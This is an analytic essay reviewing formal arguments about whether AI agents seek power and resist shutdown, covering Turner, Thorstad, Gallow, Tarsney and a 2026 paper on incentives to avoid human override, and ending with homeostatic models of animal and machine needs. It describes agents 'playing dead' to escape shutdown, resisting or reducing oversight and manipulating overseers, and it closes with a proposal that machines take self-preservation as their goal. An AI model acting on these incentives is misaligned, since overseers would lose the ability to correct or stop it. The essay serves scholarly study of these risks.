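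Turning this into a prediction requires several more assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must learn a goal, and training must be equally likely to produce any of the compatible goals. The states it can reach in the new situation, including shutdown, must all be absent from training. If developers had trained the agent to accept shutdown, Krakovna and Kramar could no longer swap the rewards freely in their proof. The proof also assumes that no reward is negative, so continuing never lowers the agent's total reward. By contrast, *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes an earlier model in which every reward is negative except for a reward of zero at shutdown. An optimal agent in that model shuts itself down as soon as it can.

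Gunter and colleagues ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown will still do so after a small change in its environment. They prove that an agent following a nearly optimal policy will, unless it "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but from which it can escape. Suppose every policy within some margin of the best possible score leads to shutdown in fewer than N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that margin will then lead to shutdown in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless it plays dead. Adding a state that lets the agent play dead can be an arbitrarily small change to the environment, but it can turn an agent that always shut down into one that never does.

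Gunter and colleagues also prove a result for language models, treating the model as the policy and each piece of text it produces as an action. They calculate a limit on how fast the probability of shutdown can fall as the prompt changes. This could help developers who can keep the conditions of use close to the conditions of testing. It doesn't contradict Krakovna and Kramar, whose agent faces entirely unfamiliar states. Gunter and colleagues also count an agent as accepting shutdown if it resists for a while before shutting down, which is weaker safety than most people would want from an off switch.

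Another challenge concerns the link between a reward function and the model that training produces. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that training never yields a model that fully satisfies its objective, even if the developers specified the objective perfectly. They divide the shortfall into three parts:

- Approximation error arises because a model of limited size can't represent the ideal solution exactly.
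- Estimation error arises because developers train on a limited sample of situations rather than on everything the model will meet in use.
- Optimisation error arises because the training algorithm stops before it finds the best version of the model.

None of these three errors can be negative, so they can't cancel out, and in practice all of them are greater than zero. A theorem about optimal policies therefore never applies exactly to a trained model. It might still be a good approximation, since an image classifier that mislabels a few pictures does roughly what its objective rewards. Dividing the shortfall into these errors doesn't show how large it will be or what the model will do instead.

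Maier and colleagues don't find this reassuring. They appeal to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good guide once people push hard to improve it. They think there will always be a gap between what developers want and what a model has learned, so they expect that optimising general-purpose systems ever harder will eventually lead to a loss of control, and they call for a limit on it. Their argument assumes instrumental convergence, so it isn't evidence for it.

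### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad raises five challenges to power-seeking theorems in a working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he focuses on three objections to Turner and colleagues.

He calls the first "premise shifting". Carlsmith's argument requires that AI systems seek power to a catastrophic degree, but the theorems concern an agent's reluctance to be shut down. Such reluctance would help to explain why people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to take over, but not why a system would try. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that patient agents will accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they don't prove it. Thorstad considers two ways of supporting the conjecture. One is that an agent will take everything it can in order to keep its options open. He replies that an agent may value its options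 without being willing to do anything to keep them, and he cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people could itself close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. The other is that agents will seek power as the formula defines it. Thorstad replies that this means only that they will put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals, as even an agent that wants to save the whales would.

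The best reply to Thorstad is that resistance to shutdown matters a great deal even without a prior wish to take over. Gunter and colleagues argue that an AI system that accepted shutdown could do only limited damage, because people would switch it off when they noticed a problem. An agent that resists, like Russell's coffee robot, has a reason to interfere with whoever controls the switch. But Thorstad is right about what the theorems prove, and this reply doesn't fill the gap Thorstad identifies. A robot might protect itself just by locking a door. The theorems' model also contains only one agent, with people as part of the environment, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power would disempower others.

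His next objection is that if the theorems were a good guide to behaviour, the danger would be easy to remove. We could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going in. In the example with four end states, if 97 dreams replace shutdown, the agent will choose a dream with probability 97/100.

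Defenders of the theorems could accept this, but developers could then make AI safe by building Dreamland. Defenders could instead say that an intelligent agent would see that all the dreams are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with that answer, but thinks it gives up the method of counting states. If 97 dreams amount to one outcome, we can infer little about whether an agent will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

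A defender can reply by counting only the differences that matter to an agent. Turner and Tadepalli do something like this in part of their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward depends on which items the agent is carrying. Two screens that show the same items are then equally good, however different they look. If most goals concern things in the outside world, such as paperclips or money, all of Dreamland may count as one poor outcome, while the outside world still offers many different ones. This saves the conclusion only by assuming something about what agents care about. Tarsney makes the general point in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that results with substantial assumptions about goals or the environment give only limited support to instrumental convergence.

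Dreamland also seems less safe outside the model. In the model, nothing can end the dream, but a real Dreamland would run on a computer that people could unplug. An agent that loved being there would have the usual reason to stop them.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, even if most rearrangements of them would favour something else. In his example, someone can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, but this doesn't show that the first person could easily have turned out that way. If the person can also commit blackmail, valued at −150, or murder, valued at −500, then 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values make some crime the best option. The person is no more likely to commit a crime than before. Thorstad thinks the same is true of an AI system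 with a reasonable, though imperfect, ability to learn values from reasonably well-chosen training. It may have far more harmful options than harmless ones without being likely to choose any of them.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is the best answer to this. They consider only goals that the agent's training did not rule out. If nothing in training bears on what an agent should value in a new situation, there is reason to say that the agent could have come out differently. The weak point is their assumption that all these goals are equally likely. Maier and colleagues note that vastly more models fit any limited set of training data than behave ideally beyond it, but they also observe that trained networks often handle new cases well when these resemble the old ones. That would be very surprising if every model that fits the data were equally likely to result from training. Some solutions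 are evidently more likely than others, and a forecast about shutdown has to take account of which ones.

Turner has come to doubt that the theorems reveal much about trained systems. In May 2023 he added a note to his introduction calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His main complaint was that it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. A reward only makes some kinds of behaviour more likely during training, so the trained network need not pursue reward or the goal that the reward function describes. A result that holds for most reward functions therefore may not hold for most of the agents that training could produce. He noted that his work with Tadepalli had treated reward more realistically, but in a 2024 memo he described both papers as irrelevant counting arguments.

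The memo provoked a long online discussion under the title *Many arguments for AI x risk are wrong* ("x risk" means existential risk). Several commenters thought Turner had gone too far. One said that programs such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, do optimise for reward directly, because they choose moves partly by searching ahead for the best result. Turner disputed this for AlphaZero, a related program, because its search relies on a learned judgement of which positions are good. Another commenter argued that engineers design reinforcement learning to maximise reward, even if it does so imperfectly. This commenter thought that if a system would be misaligned when training worked perfectly, flaws in the training were unlikely to make it safe, just as errors in the equations of orbital mechanics are unlikely to help a rocket reach the moon. That is a fair warning against relying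 on imperfect training, but it assumes a system that would be dangerous if training went perfectly. The theorems don't show that the reward functions developers actually choose would produce such a system.

Turner had also limited his criticism to language models that learn to predict text and then receive fairly light reinforcement learning, excluding systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own. A commenter asked about training powerful AI for a very long time, with rewards for results, until it learned to pursue particular outcomes in all sorts of circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because developers who train for agency may well get agency that is broad in scope. He still didn't think it was obvious that disaster would follow by default.

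## Can power-seeking be predicted when the goal is unknown?

The theorems of Turner and his colleagues apply to agents that collect rewards one step at a time. But an agent might care about something that doesn't break down into steps, such as how a long story ends. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, can represent such goals using only a set of possible outcomes, the probability of each outcome under each option, and a utility function. Two philosophers have used it to ask what we could predict about a rational agent without knowing what it wants, and they reached rather different conclusions.

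### Choosing with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants Bostrom two assumptions that he thinks people could reasonably question: that a superintelligence will have desires at all, and that, unless its designers take care, we should treat those desires as a random sample from all possible desires. He then asks whether rationality alone would bias the agent's choices. This is an undemanding test, because an agent with four options has a bias towards one of them if it is more than 25 per cent likely to choose it.

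He represents desires by giving a number to every "world", a complete way that things might turn out. The desires count as random if they meet three conditions:

- Every world has the same expected value.
- A world is as likely to exceed that value by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
- Knowing how much the agent values some worlds reveals nothing about how much it values the others.

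A world normally includes the choice the agent made, so two options never lead to exactly the same world. Gallow proves that, under these conditions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either option in a one-off decision between two. Biases appear when the agent has three or more options or makes several choices in a row.

One bias is towards options that leave less to chance. If an option might lead to any of four worlds, its expected utility averages their values, so good and bad partly cancel out. Suppose each world's value is drawn independently from the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of an option's expected utility is then σ√(Σp²), where each p is the probability of one of the worlds it might lead to. This is σ for an option with a certain outcome and σ/2 for one with four equally likely outcomes. The option with the wider spread is more often the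 best available (and more often the worst). The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three options, their probabilities of being the best are 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He also proves that, with n options, none can have a probability of being the best below 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25 per cent for three options.

The agent is also biased towards keeping its desires. Suppose it will soon choose between a and b, and can first change its desires to ones that favour a. If it does, it will get a; otherwise it will get whichever it now prefers. Even if it also cares whether its desires have changed, keeping them gives it the better of two worlds (a or b with its current desires), while changing them gives it only one (a with new desires). If the values of these three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, it will keep its desires two thirds of the time. Gallow claims only that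 the figure is above half, and expects the same mechanism to apply to many, but not all, other decisions.

The last bias is towards keeping more choices for later. In a game with ten prizes, an agent can take each day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If the prizes' values are independent draws from one distribution, the first is the best only 10 per cent of the time, so the agent will probably wait. This is the strongest of the three effects, and it resembles the result of Turner's game with the candy and the chocolate.

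Gallow denies that these biases make catastrophe the default outcome. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either. An agent could likewise be more inclined to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be unlikely to do it.

The biases also don't clearly favour extermination. The result of trying to get rid of people would depend on how they responded, which might leave a great deal to chance, and a world without other thinking beings might give an agent fewer choices. A bias towards further choices isn't even a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death and the same choice again if it lives. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires will probably play, because most of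 its possible plans begin that way. The bias towards keeping its desires seems most relevant to danger, since it could lead an agent to resist people who wanted to shut it down and retrain it, though those people might also help it get what it wants.

Like Thorstad, Gallow separates the usefulness of power from the likelihood that an agent will pursue it, which also depends on the drawbacks of doing so. Some people have replied that a superintelligence could get resources with fewer drawbacks. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks will be small is assuming something about the agent's desires. This answer works well for drawbacks like lost time, but less well for the risk of failure, which depends on what the agent can do as well as on what it wants.

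### What the random desires leave out

A reader of an early draft objected that none of Gallow's decisions includes an action like acquiring resources or improving technology. Suppose an agent can either make a million small changes to the world, or spend its first step on better technology and then make 999,999 larger changes. Given one plan of each kind, the agent may well be equally likely to prefer either. But predicting the agent's first step requires knowing how often the best of all the plans begins with the technology, and that could be nearly always.

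Gallow replied that two of the biases he describes conflict here. One favours better technology because it opens up more plans, and the other counts against it because it makes the results harder to predict. He didn't know which bias would be stronger. The reader answered that the technology would still be an advantage even if every result were predictable and the number of actions stayed the same.

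Whether an agent with an unknown goal is likely to buy a machine depends on what kind of thing it cares about. Suppose it has ten plans that begin with buying the machine and ten that don't. If the values it assigns to the 20 complete histories are independent draws from one distribution, its favourite is equally likely to be in either group. Now suppose it cares only about the object it ends up with, and can make any of ten objects with the machine but only two of them without it. If the values of the ten objects are drawn in the same way, its favourite requires the machine 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise the machine does no harm. Gallow's model can't represent this advantage because it treats two ways of getting the same object as unrelated worlds.

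Other readers objected to that feature because real agents tend to value similar outcomes similarly, which weakens the bias against leaving things to chance. If an option might lead to any of four worlds that differ only in the position of a pebble, their values won't cancel out, and the option is as likely to be the agent's favourite as one with a certain outcome.

One reader rejected the idea of a random goal as arbitrary, arguing that the only distribution that matters is the one that actual training produces. Gallow said he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, to be fair to Bostrom's thesis, and asked what alternative people had in mind. Anyone who says that most goals favour power does need to answer that question. But if the goals of real systems aren't random, we can't take reassurance about them from his results either. Gallow concludes that we need to find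 out what desires future systems are likely to have.

### Power as a set of lotteries

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is more favourable to Bostrom. In Tarsney's framework, a lottery is a list of probabilities for the possible outcomes, such as an even chance of rain or sunshine. An agent's power depends on the set of lotteries it can bring about through its present and later choices. One option gives more power than another if it leads to a wider set.

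The utilities of Tarsney's random agent are drawn from a probability distribution that must meet three conditions. Swapping the utilities of some outcomes must give an equally likely assignment, every region of possible assignments must have nonzero probability, and the agent must be almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others. The utilities of different outcomes don't have to be independent. Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of convergence, according to how the agent chooses between two options. Convergence is weak if, for every distribution that meets the conditions, the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful option as the other one. It is strict if the agent is always more likely to choose the more powerful option under these distributions, and absolute if it always does so with probability 1.

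There are several ways to say that one set of lotteries is wider than another, and he proves a result for each of four:

| Relation | Option A gives more power than option B if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | Strict |
| Interiority | A offers B's lotteries and every slight variation on them | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A satisfies inclusion after we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
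| Permuted interiority | A satisfies interiority after we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

Interiority gives the strongest result because A lets the agent improve on any lottery it would choose from B, by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Money might give an agent this kind of power if it improved the agent's chances of getting what it wanted, whatever that was. Inclusion gives a weaker result because the extra lotteries may not appeal to the agent, in which case it is indifferent between A and B.

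Relabelling lets Tarsney compare options that lead to different outcomes, but it weakens the results. Suppose option B is a fixed lottery that gives three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Option A offers a choice between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels of the first two outcomes, A contains B's lottery plus another. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second will choose B, and one with the opposite preference will choose A. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so the extra lottery doesn't make it more likely to choose A.

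Gallow had warned that some definitions make it trivial that power is useful. If power means being able to pursue your ends without sacrificing anything, then it is useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney concedes that his results for inclusion and interiority are elementary, but replies that they still have a consequence for behaviour, because an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful option will take some risk to get it. In the case of interiority, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept a small enough chance of a bad outcome to get more power.

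Tarsney also thinks that inclusion supports Bostrom's claim about survival. A destroyed agent is left with a single lottery, and an agent that survives could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, and the two disagree mainly because they describe outcomes differently. In most of the decisions Gallow considers, a world in which the agent dies is never the same as one in which it lives and does nothing, so the outcomes available to a surviving agent can't include all those available if it dies. Tarsney's description seems better if an agent cares only about the number of paperclips, but Gallow's is better if it also cares how the paperclips came about or whether it exists.

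The objection about similar outcomes applies to only some of these results. An agent that values two gardens similarly but a garden and a desert differently breaks the rule about swapping utilities. The two results that involve relabelling depend on that rule, but the proofs for inclusion and interiority don't. However, inclusion and interiority are also the hardest standards to satisfy, and Tarsney accepts that real options will rarely if ever meet either exactly, because most choices close off something.

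### Why some options can't be ranked

Tarsney proves that no single scale of power can predict, for every pair of options, which one a random agent is more likely to choose. This is because different agents want different kinds of power.

Suppose an agent faces three possible outcomes and must choose between two options. The first lets it remove any one outcome, leaving a probability of 1/2 for each of the others. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent with utilities of 0, 1 and 1 is easy to please and mainly wants to avoid the bad outcome. The first option lets it remove that outcome for an expected utility of 1, compared with 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5 from the second. An agent with utilities of 1, 0 and 0 is hard to please. It prefers the second option, which gives it an expected utility of 3/5, compared with 1/2 from the first.

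If we rescale any agent's utilities so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1, the choice depends on the utility of the middle outcome, x. The first option is worth (1 + x)/2 and the second is worth (3 + x)/5, so the agent chooses the first if x is greater than 1/3. When the three utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this happens two thirds of the time. But other distributions also meet Tarsney's conditions, including some where x is almost always close to 1 or almost always close to 0, so the probability of choosing the first option can be close to 1 or close to 0. We therefore have to know something about where the agent's goals came from to predict its choice.

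### When absolute power is within reach

The difficulty largely disappears if an agent could obtain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such an agent could choose its favourite outcome, and nothing can have a higher expected utility than that, whether the agent is easy or hard to please. Certainty is an idealisation, but small changes in the probabilities of outcomes make only small changes in expected utility, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

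An agent that already expects to do well has much less reason to gamble on gaining absolute power. Suppose success would bring its best outcome, worth 1, and failure its worst, worth 0. If the agent expects a utility of 0.3 without trying, it will try if its chance of success exceeds 30 per cent, but if it expects 0.95, it will need a chance above 95 per cent.

Tarsney notes that in a world of many rivals, even the most powerful can't get close to absolute power. Trying to gain more is risky and means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. The options then resemble the pair that can't be ranked on any scale, so instrumental convergence predicts little. The argument for a general drive towards power is therefore strongest for a single system far ahead of all others, as was Bostrom's reasoning about resources.

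Gaining power in this sense needn't reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't defer, one agent's power does limit another's, but he leaves it to others to work out formally when seeking power means disempowering someone. An agent might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. That possibility would rule out absolute convergence, since a strong enough dislike could outweigh any gain. He thinks weaker forms of convergence might still hold, because someone who knew nothing about the agent would have no reason to think it more likely to dislike power than to like it. He doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and he leaves open the possibility that training might make them predictably averse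 to power.

### A reason to avoid human override

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) tries to avoid relying on random goals. Its argument applies to any single goal that requires an agent to keep running for some time. People might override the agent by changing its goal or switching it off. Let X* be the amount of its goal that the agent would expect to achieve if nobody ever overrode it, v the probability of an override, and L the average loss when one happens. The agent then expects to achieve X* − vL.

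A paperclip machine might have an expected output of 1,000 paperclips without interference. A 10 per cent chance of an override that would reduce output by 600 on average lowers the expected output to 940. If the chance falls to 5 per cent, the expected output rises to 970. The same calculation applies to an agent that collects stamps, so Clark doesn't need to know the goal or assume a distribution over possible goals.

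Clark admits that this claim, with all its conditions, is nearly true by definition. The most important condition is that the agent sees no benefit in being overridden. If the machine expects people to stop it just before it wrecks its equipment, an override might save more paperclips than it loses. L is then negative, and the machine has a reason to want more oversight. An earlier model called the off-switch game showed that an agent unsure of its objective can have a similar reason, provided that it treats people's decisions as good evidence of what the objective should be. Clark accepts both exceptions. The argument therefore applies only to agents that regard their goals and competence as settled. Clark conjectures that such agents are the norm, but acknowledges that the present evidence counts against this.

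The argument also depends on the machine being a maximiser and on the severity of overrides staying fixed. If people intervened twice as often but much more gently, the machine might face a 20 per cent chance of losing 200 paperclips. Its expected loss would then fall from 60 paperclips to 40.

The argument also shows only the direction of the incentive, not its size. Suppose an attempt to resist oversight has a 50 per cent chance of cutting the machine's expected loss by 30 paperclips, an expected gain of 15. The attempt uses 5 paperclips and has a 20 per cent chance of provoking an override, in which the machine would lose 600. That is 540 more than the 60 it already expected to lose, so the risk adds 108 to its expected loss. The attempt would leave it 98 paperclips worse off on average, so it would do better to accept oversight. Clark's argument avoids Gallow's objections about random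 desires, but not his distinction between what it would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue.

The basic claim covers goals that an agent could achieve without human welfare. Clark argues separately that an agent whose goal requires human welfare would have no reason to destroy humanity, but might still have a reason to manipulate the few people who oversee it. Clark supposes about 20,000 overseers in a world of 8.1 billion people. Even if manipulation destroyed all the overseers' welfare, a goal that added up everyone's welfare would fall by only about 2.5 parts in a million. A gain of one thousandth of the goal would be 400 times larger than that loss. This calculation leaves out harm to anyone else, so it fails if the goal includes everyone's interest in keeping control. It also fails if the agent sees enough value in being corrected.

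Clark also tested whether current AI systems could derive the basic argument from its premises. Eight models from different companies were each given the premises ten times, in neutral language, and produced 79 answers. In 76, the model inferred that a possible override lowers the agent's expected success, and in 60 it explicitly concluded that the agent has a reason to make an override less likely or less damaging. Six of the eight models reached the full conclusion in most of their answers, according to the single AI model that scored the answers. The premises stated that overrides have no corrective value, so the test couldn't show whether any of these models would treat its own overseers' overrides that way.

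## How does a homeostatic system decide what to do?

Gallow's and Tarsney's agents rank the possible outcomes and choose the option they expect to turn out best. A thermostat regulates a single variable without ranking outcomes. An animal has many variables to regulate, can't attend to all of them at once, and often has to learn what will correct them.

### Ashby's homeostat

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby's practical test for finding an animal's essential variables is to change a variable a lot and see what follows. If a man cuts his hair from four inches to one, nothing else happens, but if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, his other vital functions soon fail too.

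Several mechanisms may protect the same variable. The glucose in human blood should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. When it falls too low, adrenaline makes the liver release more glucose, and hunger makes the person eat. When it rises too high, the liver, muscles and skin remove some of it and the kidneys excrete more. People are born with these responses. Ashby wanted to know how an animal could learn new ones, as a kitten learns how close to sit to a fire.

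His answer was a principle he called ultrastability. An ultrastable system corrects small disturbances in the ordinary way. When a variable reaches a critical limit, the system also changes its internal connections until it finds an arrangement that keeps the variable within limits.

Each of the homeostat's four units had a pivoted magnet, and the magnet's angle determined the current that the unit sent to the other three. Those currents pushed the other magnets. Some patterns of connection brought all the magnets back to the centre, while others drove them further away. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a switch in its unit moved to the next of 25 settings, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. Together, the four switches had 390,625 possible combinations.

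In one test, Ashby reversed a connection so that a unit's current pushed its magnet away from the centre. The switch went through three settings that didn't help and stopped at the fourth, which did. In another, he tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication he hadn't thought of when he built the machine. The machine found settings that were stable with the fibre in place, but became unstable again when he removed it. Ashby compared this with an automatic pilot. An ordinary one connected backwards will make every roll worse until the plane turns over. An ultrastable one would make the roll worse only until it found a setting that worked.

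The homeostat changed its settings only after they had failed, and it chose new ones at random. It made no predictions. An animal that learned this way might die from its failures before it found a good response. The machine also could not prioritise one need over another.

### Choosing between needs

An agent can set priorities if it has a score that falls as its variables move away from their targets. A simple version is:

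Score = −Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

For each variable i, the agent squares the gap between the target and the actual value, then multiplies the square by a weight, wᵢ, which reflects how much that variable matters. It adds up these weighted squares for all the variables. Because of the minus sign, bigger gaps lower the score, so the best possible score is zero.

Suppose an agent needs food and water, each with a target of 10 and a weight of 1. Food is at 4 and water at 9, so the squared gaps are 36 and 1. One unit of food would cut food's squared gap from 36 to 25, reducing the loss by 11. One unit of water would reduce the loss by only 1, so the agent eats. The next four units of food reduce the loss by 9, 7, 5 and 3. Food is then at 9, level with water, and one more unit of either reduces the loss by 1. After six units of food and one of water in total, the loss is zero. Another unit of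 food would add 1 to the loss, and the one after that would add 3, so the agent stops until its body uses something up.

The agent shifts its attention between needs because the loss squares each gap. If the gaps weren't squared, every missing unit would count the same, and a starving agent would have no reason to eat before it drank. The weights also affect the order. If water had a weight of 20, the agent would drink first. An agent may also stop slightly short of its targets when effort adds to the loss. If getting each unit added 2 points, the agent in the original example would leave both food and water at 9.

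*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) uses goals with this general shape in small simulated worlds for testing AI agents. An agent senses how much food and water its body holds, and loses points if either is below a lower threshold or above an upper one. Pihlakas stresses that eating doesn't make up for a lack of drink. The squared formula only partly captures this, because it adds the losses together. In the example, the agent would let its water fall from 9 to 7 in return for the first unit of food, because the lost water adds 8 to the total loss and the food reduces it by 11. It would refuse such an exchange if water were already very low.

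### Reward as the reduction of drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, used a similar score to explain how animals learn to meet their needs. In most reinforcement learning, a designer chooses the reward. Here it comes from the state of the animal's body. The starting point is drive, which measures how far the body is from its set points:

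D(H_t) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ,ₜ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

H_t is the body's state at time t, hᵢ,ₜ is the value of variable i at that time, and hᵢ* is its set point. The numbers n and m control the shape of the function. If both are 2, drive is the straight-line distance between the body's state and its set points. If n is 2 and m is 1, drive is the sum of squared gaps used in the food and water example.

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

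r_t = D(H_t) − D(H_t+1)

Water is therefore rewarding to a thirsty animal and punishing to one that has already had enough.

Keramati and Gutkin show that the formula matches several facts about animals when n > m > 1. For instance, food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, and a strong need for one thing makes other things less rewarding. The straight-line version also has the second effect. With food at 4 and water at 9, a unit of water shortens the distance from about 6.08 to 6, a reward of 0.08. If food were at 10, the same unit of water would earn a reward of 1.

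The formula also makes the agent cautious. If gaps are squared and the target is 10, an agent certain to end up at 8 has a loss of 4. If it instead has an even chance of ending up at 4 or 12, its average loss is 20, although the average level is still 8. The paperclip machine would be indifferent between 8 paperclips for certain and an even chance of 4 or 12.

The main theorem is that, for an animal that discounts future rewards, collecting as much reward as possible and keeping deviations as small as possible are the same task. Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive at later steps. With a discount rate of γ, the total reward is:

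(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives:

Total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, and the last bracket is the discounted total of its deviations. Since γ is less than 1, the animal can increase the reward only by reducing that total.

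If γ were 1, the bracket would drop out, and only the starting and final drives would matter. Suppose an animal starts with a drive of 10 and can reach 0 by two routes. The steady route passes through 5, while the dangerous one rises to 20 before falling to 5 and then 0. Without discounting, both routes earn a total reward of 10. With γ at 0.9, the steady route earns 9.5 and the dangerous one 7.55. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this may be why animals discount the future at all, since an animal that didn't would value a life-threatening detour as highly as a safe route, as long as it recovered later.

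An animal has to estimate how much an outcome will reduce its drive. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to their stomachs. The model explains this by assuming that animals judge water by how it tastes and feels in the mouth.

That judgement can be wrong, which may help to explain overeating. Keramati and Gutkin represent very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus to the reward for each portion. If the penalty is the square of the agent's distance from a target of 10, each portion adds one unit, and the bonus is 4, the agent eats until it reaches 12, as though its set point had moved. It still stops, because each portion beyond the target adds a larger penalty than the last while the bonus stays the same.

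The theory covers only rewards that correspond to some regulated variable in the body, so it explains only some motives, even in animals. Keramati and Gutkin say that extending it to rewards such as company or novelty remains a major challenge, and they note that parents sometimes sacrifice their own survival for their young.

### Acting before the need arises

Animals often act before anything has gone wrong, which an agent that only corrects errors can't do. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature, but when rats received a signal before each daily injection, the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent using the drive formula learned the same response, because warming up early reduced its total deviation.

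In 1988 Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the term "allostasis" for regulation that anticipates needs. *Stratodynamics* gives some everyday examples: the hormone cortisol rises before a person wakes, blood pressure rises before exertion, and the body may release insulin at the sight or smell of food. The targets can also change with circumstances, since running requires higher blood pressure than sleeping. In *Allostasis* (2012), Sterling argued that the goal of regulation is to promote survival and reproduction by continually adjusting the body's internal conditions, rather than to keep them constant, and that relying on correcting errors would be inefficient.

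Critics reply that Bernard and Cannon already knew that healthy bodies vary, and some doubt that the term "allostasis" adds anything. But as *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement* observes, hardly anyone denies that brains anticipate, and many researchers now distinguish "reactive" from "predictive" homeostasis.

Part of this dispute is about words, but Keramati and Gutkin identify a difference that an experiment could test. In their reading, allostasis prepares the body by shifting a set point, and the preparations are reflexes, such as shivering at a sign of cold. In their own model, the set point stays fixed, and an animal can learn any action that helps, such as pressing a lever for warmth before the cold arrives.

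Movable set points make it harder to say when a system has enough. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that a set point rising with experience could explain drug tolerance, and so addiction. If every dose raised the target by as much as it moved the agent towards it, the agent would never reach the target, even though its goal was bounded at each moment. Constant preparation can also cause harm. *Bridging physiology and psychology* describes "allostatic load", the wear and tear on a body whose stress responses are chronically too active or not active enough.

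### Staying in expected states

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a still more general account, in which organisms stay alive by keeping "surprise" low. He starts from the fact that each kind of organism occupies only a small range of the states it could be in. A living fish, for example, is nearly always in water. The surprise of a state is −ln p, where p is the probability of finding that kind of organism in it. A state with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 1/100 has a surprise of about 4.6.

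An organism can't usually calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. Friston proposes that it instead minimises free energy, a quantity that is easier to calculate and is never lower than the surprise. It can do this by changing its beliefs to fit what it senses, or by acting so that what it senses fits its expectations. For example, someone who expects to be warm but feels cold might put on a coat.

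Keramati and Gutkin connect this to their theory by assuming that the probability of a bodily state is proportional to e^(−D), where D is the drive in that state. Surprise and drive then differ only by a constant, so an animal that reduces one also reduces the other.

Critics say the free-energy account can't be tested. One well-known objection is that a creature trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Defenders answer that animals expect to eat and move around, so they would find a long stay very surprising. This answers the objection, but if theorists can choose an animal's expectations to fit whatever it does, no behaviour can count against the account. They could even describe the paperclip machine as a system that expects to be surrounded by paperclips. Friston accepts that the general principle can't be falsified and compares it to a principle of mechanics.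 Researchers can still test particular models built on it, provided they fix the expectations beforehand.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning is easier to test because it specifies its variables and its definition of reward. Suppose an animal gets 1 gram of something it needs each time it presses a lever, and after an hour the portion drops to 0.125 grams. Keramati and Gutkin predict a short burst of pressing while the animal makes up the unexpected shortfall, then a slower steady rate. Older negative-feedback models predict no burst.

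### Building machines with needs

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) propose machines that regulate their internal states and have something equivalent to feelings, which would indicate how well the machines were doing. They point out that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. They think an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as its overarching goal, as living things do. Their stated aims are to produce these equivalents of feeling, to make machines work better in a range of environments, and to provide a way to study consciousness and intelligence.

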